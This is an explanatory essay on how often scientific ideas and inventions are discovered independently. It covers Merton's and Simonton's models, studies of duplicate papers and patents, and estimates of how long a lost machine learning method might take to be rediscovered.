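# Independent reinvention of machine learning ideas

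## What independent discovery means and why its rate matters

Independent discovery occurs when two or more people or groups find the same idea without learning it from one another. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of evolution by natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases. Machine learning, in which programs improve by fitting to data, has its own examples. A leading one is backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all modern neural networks.

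If a machine learning method vanished from every paper and every memory, but the rest of today's mathematics and hardware remained, how soon would someone find it again? The answer matters to governments and companies that keep methods secret, because secrecy gains them, at most, the time until an outsider finds the method. It also matters to research funders. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that duplicated effort on a hard problem is often not wasteful, because nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, must work on it before a solution becomes likely. A funder who cuts the number to one may lose the discovery, at least for some years.

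### Multiples, singletons and independence

A multiple is a discovery that two or more people or groups made independently, whether at the same time or years apart. A singleton has, as far as anyone knows, only one discoverer, but nobody can prove that an earlier discovery does not exist. For example, in January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 728 on a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A forum participant with a good record of finding older solutions to supposedly new results searched for one and found nothing, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the write-up of the proof, says that an older solution could still turn up.

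A discovery is independent if the discoverer did not learn the idea, directly or indirectly, from the other discoverer. Indirect learning makes independence hard to judge. In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, the psychologist Simonton (2018) recounts the case of the achromatic lens, which removes color distortion from telescopes. Chester Moore Hall devised one around 1728 and kept it secret. John Dollond, already working on the same problem, heard of Hall's lens indirectly, reconstructed it and patented it in 1758. Dollond did the reconstruction himself, but he had learned from Hall that it could be done. This knowledge of possibility, knowing that someone has achieved a result without knowing how, spares the searcher the fear that the search is hopeless. Dollond could otherwise have had reason for that fear, because Newton had declared such a telescope impossible.

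Many celebrated multiple discoveries were only partly independent. In a 1959 paper on simultaneous discovery, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn counted twelve pioneers of the conservation of energy. *Kuhn Revisited*, a historian's later re-examination, extends the group to twenty and finds that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work.

The test is even harder to apply to AI systems, since a model may have learned a solution in training. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, draws on a community register of work on Erdős problems. In about two dozen entries, an AI system solved a problem with little human help and people found comparable literature only afterward. Each could be a true multiple, or the system could have partly recalled a text from its training. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark for scientific rediscovery,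 excludes problems that a model's own lineage has solved because the model "has in effect seen" the answer. Even an isolated system may benefit indirectly from knowledge that a result is possible. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers cut a team of AI agents off from the internet and gave it a conjecture of Erdős about points in the plane. The agents arrived at the central architecture of a counterexample that an OpenAI model had already found. But the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had announced its result, so they knew that the conjecture was false.

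A missing idea may be forgotten or suppressed. A forgotten method is one that somebody once knew or published but that the people who need it no longer know. A good literature search can recover it without anyone rediscovering it. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), note that mathematicians have wasted effort on Erdős problems that others had already solved. On the online index of those problems, "open" means roughly that at least one professional looked for a published solution and didn't find one. A suppressed method is one that someone deliberately keeps from circulation by secrecy, law or agreement, as Hall did with his lens. A literature search can't recover a suppressed method, though people often still know that it is possible.

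### Simultaneous discovery and rediscovery after a gap

Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of inheritance from pea plants in 1865, but his work had little effect. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak announced the same laws within weeks of one another. This was both a simultaneous discovery by three people and a rediscovery after 35 years. When several people discover something at nearly the same time, it shows that they had reached the problem before any of them could read the others' answer. A rediscovery after a long gap shows how long an idea can remain undiscovered by people who lack access to it.

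Most of the available data on independent discovery come from ideas that were found again before news of the first discovery had spread, whereas a lost machine learning method would be found again after it had been forgotten. Publication normally ends the search for an idea. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that the people best able to find a published idea again are also likely to hear of it and move on to something else. Long-gap rediscoveries could therefore be rare in the record even if lost ideas were easy to recover. Simonton reports that the average interval between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about 2 in the twentieth, and suggests that faster communication may explain the drop. If so, the drop tells us little about how hard the ideas were to find.

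### From a derivation to a method in use

The history of machine learning adds a further complication, which needs a short account of what these methods do. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve to the next layer. The error is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, for instance the sum of the squared differences. Training means finding weights that make the error small. Gradient descent does this by repeated small steps: for each weight *w* it takes the slope of the error *E* with respect to that weight and moves the weight the other way,

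*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*,

where η is a small step size. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. Measuring the slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take a separate run of the network for every weight, and large networks have billions of them. An efficient way to get all the slopes at once is therefore worth a great deal.

Accounts of who was first with a method tend to combine four separate events. First, someone derives the idea, perhaps as pure mathematics or as a tool for steering rockets. Someone then applies it to learning, which requires noticing that the mathematics applies to a network's weights. Next, someone shows convincingly that it works on a problem other researchers care about. Finally, the field adopts it. One person may do all of this in a year, or different people may do it over decades, some unaware that the derivation already existed.

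The dates of an idea's derivation, demonstration and adoption can be far apart. Mendel had both the derivation and the experiments in 1865, but others did not adopt his work until 1900. A historian who compares the date of one person's derivation with the date of another's demonstration will measure neither the time between the two derivations nor the time between the two demonstrations. If a method were lost today, the derivation alone would not restore it, because a formula in an engineering thesis is of no use to people training neural networks until somebody connects it to their problem and gives them grounds to trust it.

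### When two discoveries are the same

Whether a discovery counts as a multiple also depends on how specifically one describes it. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but Simonton says their versions were radically different and that Newton's clumsier one held back English mathematics for more than a century. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of the same theorem, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, about four hours apart. According to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

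The conservation of energy is a more troublesome example. In *The Conservation of Energy*, Bowler and Morus (2020) ask whether its discoverers found the same thing. Their account starts with the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who held in 1824 that heat does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, with none of it used up. James Joule argued in the 1840s that heat turns into motive force. The word "energy" came into use for the conserved quantity only late in this history. A historian can list both men under the conservation of energy, but they disagreed on the central point of whether heat is used up when it does work.

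A narrow description of a discovery can leave out a lot, as an experiment described in Simonton's *Creativity in Science* shows. At separate lunches, the cognitive psychologist Herbert Simon asked eight colleagues, all good applied mathematicians, for a smooth function that behaves like a straight line for small values and like an exponential for large ones. Five produced one within minutes. Without knowing it, they had written down Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, which earned him a Nobel Prize. If only the formula counts, this was a remarkably fast rediscovery. But Simon had posed the question and told them what shape the answer should have, and none of the five had any physics to connect it to.

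It makes sense to describe a lost machine learning method by what it does. A replacement counts as a rediscovery if it does the same job with similar resources, even if its notation and derivation differ from the original's. Rediscovery is more likely under this standard than under one that requires an identical method.

### Three explanations of multiples

One classical explanation of multiples starts from exceptional individuals. On this view, great discoveries require abilities that very few people have, so an idea whose finder had died in childhood would wait, perhaps forever, for someone equally able. Multiples are hard to reconcile with the strict form of this view. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how other scientists made them again. Merton offered a milder version in which a genius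 does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so losing the genius would delay a discovery but not prevent it.

Another answer is that ideas become ripe for discovery when the state of knowledge allows, which historians often call the zeitgeist. Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the prerequisite knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators attend to the problem. If one investigator missed a discovery after that point, another would almost certainly make it soon, but before that point a replacement would be nearly impossible. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber went furthest, writing that Mendel's laws could have been discovered only in 1900 and infallibly had to be discovered then. Mendel had already derived them by 1865, so Kroeber's claim is false about when the laws could be derived, but it is more plausible about when other scientists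 would adopt them.

The remaining explanation is that many people try and some succeed by chance. Each attempt has a small probability of success, so some ideas have two finders and others have none. If the average number of independent finders per idea is μ, the probability of exactly *k* finders follows the Poisson distribution, *e*^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!. With μ = 1, about 37% of ideas would have no finder, 37% one, 18% two and 8% three or more. On this view, people miss many ideas they could discover, and a lost idea is replaced only when another attempt happens to succeed.

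Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, summarizes a test of the three explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance received the most support, followed by the zeitgeist. His main argument against inevitability is that discoveries with two finders far outnumber those with three or more, while a deterministic process ought to produce the reverse. This argument is weaker than it looks because publication stops the count. Once two people have announced an idea, a third who would have reached it the next year never gets the opportunity, however inevitable the idea was. A Poisson model also requires a large number of ideas with no finder, which nobody can observe. Chance and ripeness are compatible, since ripeness may set the average number of finders while luck determines the number for each idea. Simonton eventually combined features of all three explanations into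 one probabilistic account.

### The rediscovery rate

The rediscovery rate, *r*, is the chance per year that someone finds an idea that is not available to them. If *r* stays constant, the chance that nobody finds the idea in a given year is 1 − *r*, and the chance that nobody finds it for *n* years running is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance of rediscovery within *n* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

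If an abandoned idea has a 3% chance of being rediscovered each year, it has about a 46% chance of being rediscovered within 20 years (1 − 0.97^20) and an even chance within roughly 23 years. Clancy uses this reasoning to estimate from counts of simultaneous discovery how long an abandoned idea would take to be rediscovered.

If *N* people each have an independent chance *p* of finding the idea in a year, then *r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is one in a thousand, thirty people give a rate of about 3%, and three hundred give about 26%. The three explanations differ in what they imply about *p* and *N*. If genius explains discovery, *p* is close to zero for all but a few people. If ripeness explains it, *p* jumps for everybody once the prerequisites are in place. If chance dominates, *p* is small for everybody and the number of searchers matters most.

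A constant rate is a simplifying assumption. Clancy notes that the rate could rise as people make discoveries close to the missing idea, or fall as researchers move on to other questions. With a different rate *r*ₜ in each year, the chance that the idea stays lost is the product of the yearly values 1 − *r*ₜ. Rates also differ between ideas, because more people work on problems that look important, and between the four events in a method's history. For example, the rate could be high for deriving a method and much lower for turning it into a working technique that people who train networks trust.

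## Historical lists of discoveries made more than once

The earliest systematic evidence on independent discovery comes from lists of cases. Ogburn and Thomas searched histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention for ideas that two or more people had reached separately. They found 148 and listed the discoverers' names and dates for each. The entry for sunspots, for example, lists four astronomers, including Galileo, all with the date 1611.

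Ogburn and Thomas argued that the supply of inborn ability in a large population changes little between generations, so differences in what people invent must come mostly from the knowledge and tools their culture already has. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, that nobody can know it in advance, and that it does not depend on a single inventor.

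The claim about single inventors is well supported for the 148 inventions on the list, but much less so for inventions in general, because Ogburn and Thomas did not count the inventions that had only one inventor. Inventions made more than once would be about half of the total if the histories they searched contained 300 comparable inventions, but about 1% if there were 15,000.

### Merton's list and the forestalled discovery

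Merton published a larger collection in 1961. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, report that it contained 264 multiple discoveries from 1600 to 1950. Of these, 179 had two discoverers (doublets) and 51 had three (triplets). Another 17 had four discoverers, 6 had five, 8 had six, 1 had seven and 2 had nine.

In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton also proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those missing from such lists because they have only one known discoverer. Publication usually ends the search, so only one discoverer may be on record even if someone else would have made the same discovery a month later.

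Merton drew part of his evidence from how scientists behave. He argued that they care so much about priority because they expect someone else to make the same discovery, and the historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. One of Merton's later examples is a book about the surgeon William Halsted. It repeats a colleague's description of Halsted as indifferent to priority, then some twenty pages later prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of another man's work by five or six years. Merton also mentions an American information exchange for biologists, whose stated purposes included sparing them the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that someone else had already done the work.

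This shows that scientists believe their rivals are close, but not how often they are right. Merton's hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a multiple discovery confirms it, and a discovery made only once can always be explained as one that others would have made if it had not been published first. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

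Still, some discoveries made only once had no other likely discoverer at the time. Whitty describes a conjecture about coloring the edges of certain networks, which Fiorini and Wilson put forward in 1977 and Fisk reached independently at about the same time. The only known proof is in Tom Fowler's 1998 doctoral dissertation. It is long, relies partly on a computer, and uses techniques that only a small, well-coordinated group of specialists had mastered. Whitty judges that a second proof that year was very unlikely.

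Merton thought that an idea found by several people has a better chance of entering common use, because science loses some published ideas that nobody notices. But repetition may not help until the idea has a use. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. The mathematician Peter Cameron, whom Whitty quotes, suggests that the theorem had not seemed worth pursuing until it became useful through the classification of the finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of finite groups.

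### The chance model

In the early 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to 1,000 blindfolded people reaching into a tree for 1,000 apples. On average one hand reaches each apple, but some apples get several hands and others none. Simonton developed this picture into a statistical model that researchers can use to estimate the number of missing cases from the pattern of known ones.

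The model assumes that each possible discovery has a Poisson-distributed number of independent finders, with the same mean μ for all of them. The share of ideas with exactly two finders is then *e*^(−μ) μ² / 2, and the share with exactly three is *e*^(−μ) μ³ / 6. Dividing the second by the first cancels most of the terms and leaves μ / 3. Therefore

μ = 3 × triplets ÷ doublets.

Estimating μ doesn't require knowing how many ideas had one finder or none. With Merton's counts, μ is 3 × 51 ÷ 179, or about 0.85. The share of ideas that nobody finds is *e*^(−0.85), about 43%. The share with one finder is 0.85 times that, or 36%, which leaves 21% with two or more. About 37% of the ideas that somebody found would be multiples.

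Price's apple example corresponds to a Poisson distribution with μ = 1, which predicts 184 doublets and 61 triplets per thousand ideas. These numbers are close to Merton's 179 and 51, which helped make the model attractive. However, a Poisson distribution that matches Merton's doublets and triplets predicts about 13 ideas with four or more finders, and he had 34. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in three other collections: 1,434 multiples that they attribute to Simonton, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they assembled from citation records.

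A natural explanation for the long tail is that some ideas are easier or more attractive to find than others. If each idea has its own mean number of finders, and these means follow an exponential distribution, in which low values are the most common, then the number of ideas falls by a constant factor with each additional finder. The table compares this model with the simple Poisson model, both fitted to Merton's doublets and triplets.

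| Finders per idea | Merton's list | Same mean for all ideas | Mean varies between ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 490 | 2,205 |
| 1 | unknown | 419 | 628 |
| 2 | 179 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 | 2 |

The model with a varying mean fits Merton's list better than the simple model in every row where the two differ, though it still predicts too few ideas with six or more finders. It also implies that nobody found about 72% of the possible ideas, compared with 43% in the simple model. Similarly, simulations in which researchers hear of each other's results, or in which the stock of ideas runs down, reproduce the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger multiples but give different figures for how many ideas nobody finds. The lists therefore don't give a firm estimate of how many ideas people miss.

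They also do not fully settle whether the discoveries were inevitable. Even a good Poisson fit would be compatible with ripeness, and a low μ does not mean that an idea would have stayed undiscovered, because μ excludes people who would have made the discovery later if nobody had published it. If an estimated 36% of ideas had one finder, other people might still have found those ideas later.

Li and colleagues accept that the long tail contradicts the Poisson model but argue that it supports Merton's central claim that discoveries come from their historical context rather than from isolated genius. This seems right for the ideas in the tail. If nine people found something independently, losing any one of them would hardly have mattered. But a long tail also means that many finders cluster on some ideas while others have few, and the ideas with few finders could be lost for a long time.

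Li and colleagues' own collection is weak evidence of independent discovery. They started with 12,564 highly cited papers that later authors tend to cite without citing the work those papers built on. They counted two of these papers as multiples if both had the same most-cited reference. By this test, papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing are multiples because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. So are two 1953 papers on the double helix of DNA, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data, and Li and colleagues describe the multiples in their collections as "not independent".

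### Selection, sameness and independence

People who compile lists find famous cases first, and famous cases may have unusually many finders. The lists are consistent with this, since μ falls as they get longer. Ogburn and Thomas's list has 90 doublets and 36 triplets, which gives a μ of 1.2. Merton's larger list gives 0.85. Simonton tested the three explanations of discovery on 579 multiples, including 449 doublets and 104 triplets, which give a μ of about 0.7. Under the simple Poisson model, the share of ideas that nobody finds rises across the three lists from 30% to 43% to 50%. μ probably falls because further searching mostly turns up obscure pairs. If so, a still longer list would lower it again.

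In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner challenged the simple chance model on different grounds. They proposed that each discovery makes a duplicate less likely, because news of it spreads and other researchers stop looking. The interval between duplicate discoveries has shrunk over the centuries, which fits their account. Defenders of the chance model can reply that adding communication to a simulation barely changes the mix of doublets and triplets. Communication also can't explain why Merton's list has more ideas with many finders than a Poisson distribution predicts, since it should leave fewer. Probably publication does cut some searches short, and a few ideas also attract many researchers before anyone publishes.

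Critics have also complained about what compilers count as the same discovery. The management scholar Michaël Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge that the 1922 list "went on to be pilloried for imprecision" on this point. Kuhn had the same doubt about his own pioneers of energy conservation. In a passage that Whitty quotes, he writes that the elements of the theory emerged quickly and untidily, but not yet the theory itself.

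One response is to count something smaller than theories. Whitty suggests theorems, which have more definite boundaries, and finds many multiples among them. Many of these followed soon after another result made the problem solvable. Around 2003, for instance, three people or groups independently proved the same property of Moufang loops, a type of algebraic structure, and all three proofs depended on the same 70-page theorem from 1987. This is good evidence for ripeness, though it also shows how much the people behind a multiple can have in common. Theorems can have unclear boundaries too. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin share credit for a founding result on which problems are hard for computers, but Whitty calls Levin's version only "roughly equivalent" to Cook's.

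It can be as hard to tell whether two discoveries were independent as whether they were the same. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson both proved that every finite division ring is commutative, meaning roughly that in any finite number system that allows division, the order of multiplication makes no difference. They were at the same institution at the time and in close contact. The evidence for independence is much stronger for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. They were published in Japan in 1712, in a posthumous work by Takakazu Seki, and in Switzerland in 1713, in a posthumous work by Jacob Bernoulli. Historians who examined possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent. A list that gives both pairs equal weight will overstate how much evidence it contains, but removing the doubtful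 pairs would still leave some very convincing ones.

### Famous inventions

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2011) makes the strongest claim about inventions, that almost every significant new technology came from two or more teams who invented it independently at nearly the same time. The steamboat is one of his clearest cases. A historian he cites names eight inventors, though popular accounts credit Robert Fulton. Before the United States had a federal patent system, different states granted steamboat patents to different claimants.

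Lemley gives several reasons to expect this. A new demand attracts many inventors at once, and so does a sudden improvement in a component, such as a cheaper, longer-lasting battery. Inventors also take small steps from the same starting point, and physics limits what will work. Following the economic historian Joel Mokyr, he adds that simultaneous invention becomes more common as more people gain access to the same knowledge. In Lemley's view, the exceptions often came from accidents or failed experiments rather than deliberate searches. This would make accidental discoveries harder to replace, since nobody else may have been looking for them.

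Lemley's evidence doesn't quite support "almost every". He takes Ogburn and Thomas to have found that singletons are rare, but their list contains only multiples, so it cannot show this. Some of his examples are improvements rather than independent inventions. Thomas Edison's bamboo filament, for instance, improved a lamp that Sawyer and Man had already developed. Lemley also reports that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. This is good evidence that much infringement is innocent. But a company can infringe a broad patent without having made the same invention, and the figures exclude patents that are never litigated.

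Lemley sees the main consequence as one for patent law. US law refuses patents on inventions that would be obvious to ordinary workers in the field, and the usual justification for patents is that the reward draws out inventions the public would otherwise not get. If a second inventor was only months behind, the public gained little in return for the monopoly. Patent offices that took this theory seriously would reject most of the important inventions in history. Lemley considers other justifications, such as rewarding whoever brings an invention to market or teaches it to the public, and finds that they fit the history little better. He tentatively suggests that patents may be useful because they start races, in which fear of losing to a rival makes everyone work faster, though he admits that the historical support for this is uneven. If he is right, some of the multiples on the lists exist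 because there was a prize for coming first, and fewer people would search for an idea without such a prize.

James Watt's broad steam engine patents led other inventors to look for engines that did not infringe them. According to Lemley, one of these alternatives made steam engines practical. The rivals knew about Watt's engine, so this was not a rediscovery, but it suggests that people who can't use a method may find a different one that does the same job.

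A better test of Lemley's claim would start from a list of inventions that nobody had chosen for having several inventors. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, did this with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He took the roughly 190 entries from 1800 to 1970 and searched for other people who had worked on each. He sorted what he found into three categories:

- **Descriptions.** Someone else described the same basic idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 1926 Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device similar to the transistor, two decades before Bell Labs built one, though the materials of the time would almost certainly have made a working version impossible.
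- **Serious efforts.** Someone else tried to build the invention using a workable concept, whether or not they succeeded. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did, but failed.
- **Successes or near-successes.** Someone else had a version that worked or came close, as with the jet engines of Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain.

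Potter found a multiple of some kind for 105 of the 190 inventions, or 55%. Of these, 72 (38% of all 190) had multiple successes or near-successes, and the other 33 had only rival descriptions or efforts that fell short. The proportion with any multiple effort changed little between 1800 and 1970 and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. He found no independent effort for the remaining 85. Some rivals have surely left no trace, but 85 out of 190 is a lot of exceptions to Lemley's rule.

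His three categories roughly correspond to the stages from deriving a method to making it work. A description like Lilienfeld's shows that people could come up with the idea, but only a success shows that someone could have put it to use. The 38% figure is a better guide than the 55% figure to whether a lost technique would be reinvented in working form.

Potter had to make many judgment calls. He excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber because Hancock apparently started work only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He kept cases in which one inventor merely knew of another's efforts, and he generally accepted historians' judgment that two efforts were independent. Samuel Morse's telegraph is a fairly clear case of independent invention. Francisco Salvá proposed an electrical telegraph in 1804 and others built versions over the next dozen years, but Morse seems to have known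 nothing of this work when he began in 1832. Potter's percentages are not annual rates, because the efforts he pairs could be decades apart.

Potter's figures are far higher than the few percent that Clancy estimates for scientific papers as a whole. Potter suspects this is because he looked only at the most important inventions, which tend to solve problems that many people already care about. His list also includes discoveries whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction, and he takes this as weak evidence that such ideas are not especially likely to be missed. For stronger evidence, he would have to separate these discoveries from inventions that people were already looking for and compare the two groups, which he considers very difficult.

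## How often papers and patents duplicate one another

Potter's percentages describe inventions important enough to appear on a timeline. Other researchers have looked for duplicates among projects, papers and patents in general, most of which never become famous. Their estimates of the duplication rate are mostly around 3% or lower.

### Duplicate papers

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. In *Competition in Science* (1974) he reported that more than 60% had been scooped at least once, meaning that another scientist had published their discovery first. In the same survey, 1.2% said they had already been scooped on their current project. From this figure Clancy estimates that about 2.5% of projects are scooped, assuming that respondents were on average halfway through their projects and that the risk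 was constant.

Both figures can be right if the average respondent had already done about 40 projects, because at a 2.5% risk per project, the chance of never being scooped in 40 projects is 0.975^40, or 36%. Forty is a lot for an average academic, so either the risk was somewhat higher than 2.5% or some respondents were remembering rival results that only resembled their own. Only 16% said they had been scooped more than once, compared with the roughly 26% expected by chance. Some of those who were scooped may have moved to less competitive subjects, since Hagstrom found that competition leads scientists to change specialties.

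A scientist who learns early of a rival's work can stop before finishing a duplicate, so the rate of duplication also depends on how freely scientists discuss their work. In *For Money or Glory?*, Hong and Walsh (2008) compared Hagstrom's survey with one from 1998 and found that scientists had become more secretive. Only 13% of experimental biologists in the later survey felt safe discussing ongoing work with everyone doing similar research. Secrecy was most closely related to fear of getting scooped. Hagstrom's figures may therefore be too low for more recent decades.

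Structural biology has better records. Researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules normally deposit each finished structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing. The archive usually keeps the structure confidential until the paper appears, so if two teams deposit closely related proteins before either has published, they were almost certainly working in parallel. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to study races between teams and found that the losers received 21% fewer citations. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. According to Clancy, an earlier version of the study found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent team.

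This figure is close to the estimate from Hagstrom's survey, but it comes from dated deposits instead of memory. It leaves out teams that heard about a rival and gave up before depositing anything. Proteins are also unusually well-defined targets. Everyone in the field knows that a given protein has a structure and that finding it could be worth a paper, so two teams only have to choose the same protein and do the work. By contrast, someone has to think of a new training method before teams can compete to finish it.

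Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for duplicated ideas in evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary theory to disease. They compiled the technical words in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones in papers from 2007 to 2011. A new word usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197, or 5.6%, were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of these papers had the same author, and Clancy guesses that the true rate of independent discovery is closer to 2–3%. The method also misses any idea that two authors described in different words, and it can't distinguish independent discovery from two authors picking up a word at the same talk.

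Bikard searched for duplicates in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. He found 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side within the same parentheses, probably to credit both with the same discovery. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* lists his four measures of how alike the two papers are: how often authors cite them together, how similar their texts are, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

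The pairs contain at most 0.07% of PubMed's papers. But Bikard could detect a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and at least three papers citing both were available in full text. Clancy could not determine how many papers met these conditions. If one in 40 did, the pairs would make up about 3% of the eligible papers, and if more did, the share would be lower. Bikard's method also depends on how scientists divide credit, so it cannot find a twin that everybody ignored.

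### Duplicate patents

Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. If two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years and gets a duplication rate of 0.02%, even if every case is counted as a true duplicate. This is about a hundredth of the rate for papers. It probably greatly underestimates how often inventors have the same idea, because an inventor who finds a rival's patent in a search has good reason not to apply.

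When an examiner rejects a patent application because the invention is not new, the file lists the earlier patent, so these rejections identify inventors who reached an invention after someone else. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners cited about 14% of them as grounds for rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017.

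Many of these overlaps are partial, since applicants often start with broad claims and narrow them when an examiner objects. To correct for this, Clancy uses another study, in which 56% of applications were rejected for lack of novelty at some point and 32% failed in the end. If lack of novelty had caused every failure, 57% of the applications rejected on that ground (32 ÷ 56) would have failed. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives 8% of patents reinvented over a decade, or about 0.8% a year.

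Clancy calls this an upper estimate but hesitates to rely on it. It includes people who knew of a patent and tried to get a variation of it past the examiner, and it excludes people who could have reinvented the idea but found the patent first. Still, it is the only one of these figures that covers reinvention many years later, the kind a lost idea would need.

Around 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting until it granted them. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that this reduced the number of later applications that conflicted with pending ones by 5–15%. Presumably, that share of the overlap had come from inventors who didn't know about the earlier application. Most of the overlap persisted even with earlier publication, either because inventors hadn't searched properly or because they were deliberately working close to a known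 invention.

Inventors who reach the same idea at the same time may not have worked independently. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied patents from 3GPP, the consortium that develops mobile phone standards. They used attendance lists for 77 meetings of one working group between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 companies. Because all members could read the documents after each meeting, they could separate the effect of seeing the same information from that of meeting in person. Both made similar patents more likely, but meeting in person had the stronger effect, raising the likelihood by up to about five times.

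The result suggests that many near-simultaneous patents come from conversation. However, Kang and Bekkers assume that engineers who attended the same meeting talked to each other, and those engineers may already have been working on the same problem. Even if the engineers did talk, their solutions could still be independent if they learned only which problem needed solving, but not if they heard hints of a solution.

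Such leaks rarely leave evidence, but Hong and Walsh recount an exception from the late 1980s. The physicist Paul Chu submitted two papers on a new superconductor in which a key formula had Yb (ytterbium) instead of Y (yttrium). News of the discovery leaked with the error in it, and some rivals followed the wrong formula. Chu said the error was an honest mistake. If he had written the formula correctly, any rival who succeeded with it might have looked like an independent discoverer.

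### From duplicates to lost ideas

Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an abandoned idea would stay lost. Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that someone else publishes the idea in that time is 2–3%. If the researcher drops the project and this chance stays the same every year, the probability that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54–67%. At 10% a year, the probability would be 12%. The table shows results for other rates and periods, including the 0.8% rate from patent rejections.

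| Chance of rediscovery per year | Still lost after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% | 67% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

Studies of papers measure the chance of a duplicate during some window, such as the life of a project, rather than an annual rate, so the annual rate they imply depends on the window's length. Clancy notes that if a project takes two years, a 2–3% risk of duplication over that time implies a 74–82% chance that a lost idea would still be lost after 20 years. If the window were six months, the same risk would imply a chance of about 30–45%.

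The calculation also assumes that the rate never changes. With a starting rate of 2.5% a year, the chance that the idea is still lost after 20 years is 60% if the rate stays constant, 34% if it doubles every ten years, and 75% if it halves every ten years. Counts of near-simultaneous discoveries can't show which of these is most realistic, because they cover only a short period around the first discovery. Evidence for longer periods has to come from cases like the Cold War, when borders kept discoveries from spreading.

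Clancy also simplifies by treating all ideas as equally likely to be found. If instead 90% of ideas had a 1% chance of rediscovery each year and the other 10% had a 16% chance, the average would still be 2.5%. After 20 years, 82% of the unpopular ideas would still be lost, compared with 3% of the popular ones. Overall, 74% would be lost, more than the 60% that a uniform rate of 2.5% would give. Using an average rate therefore overstates how easy it is to replace ideas in general, but greatly understates it for the most popular ones.

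### Why important ideas have more finders

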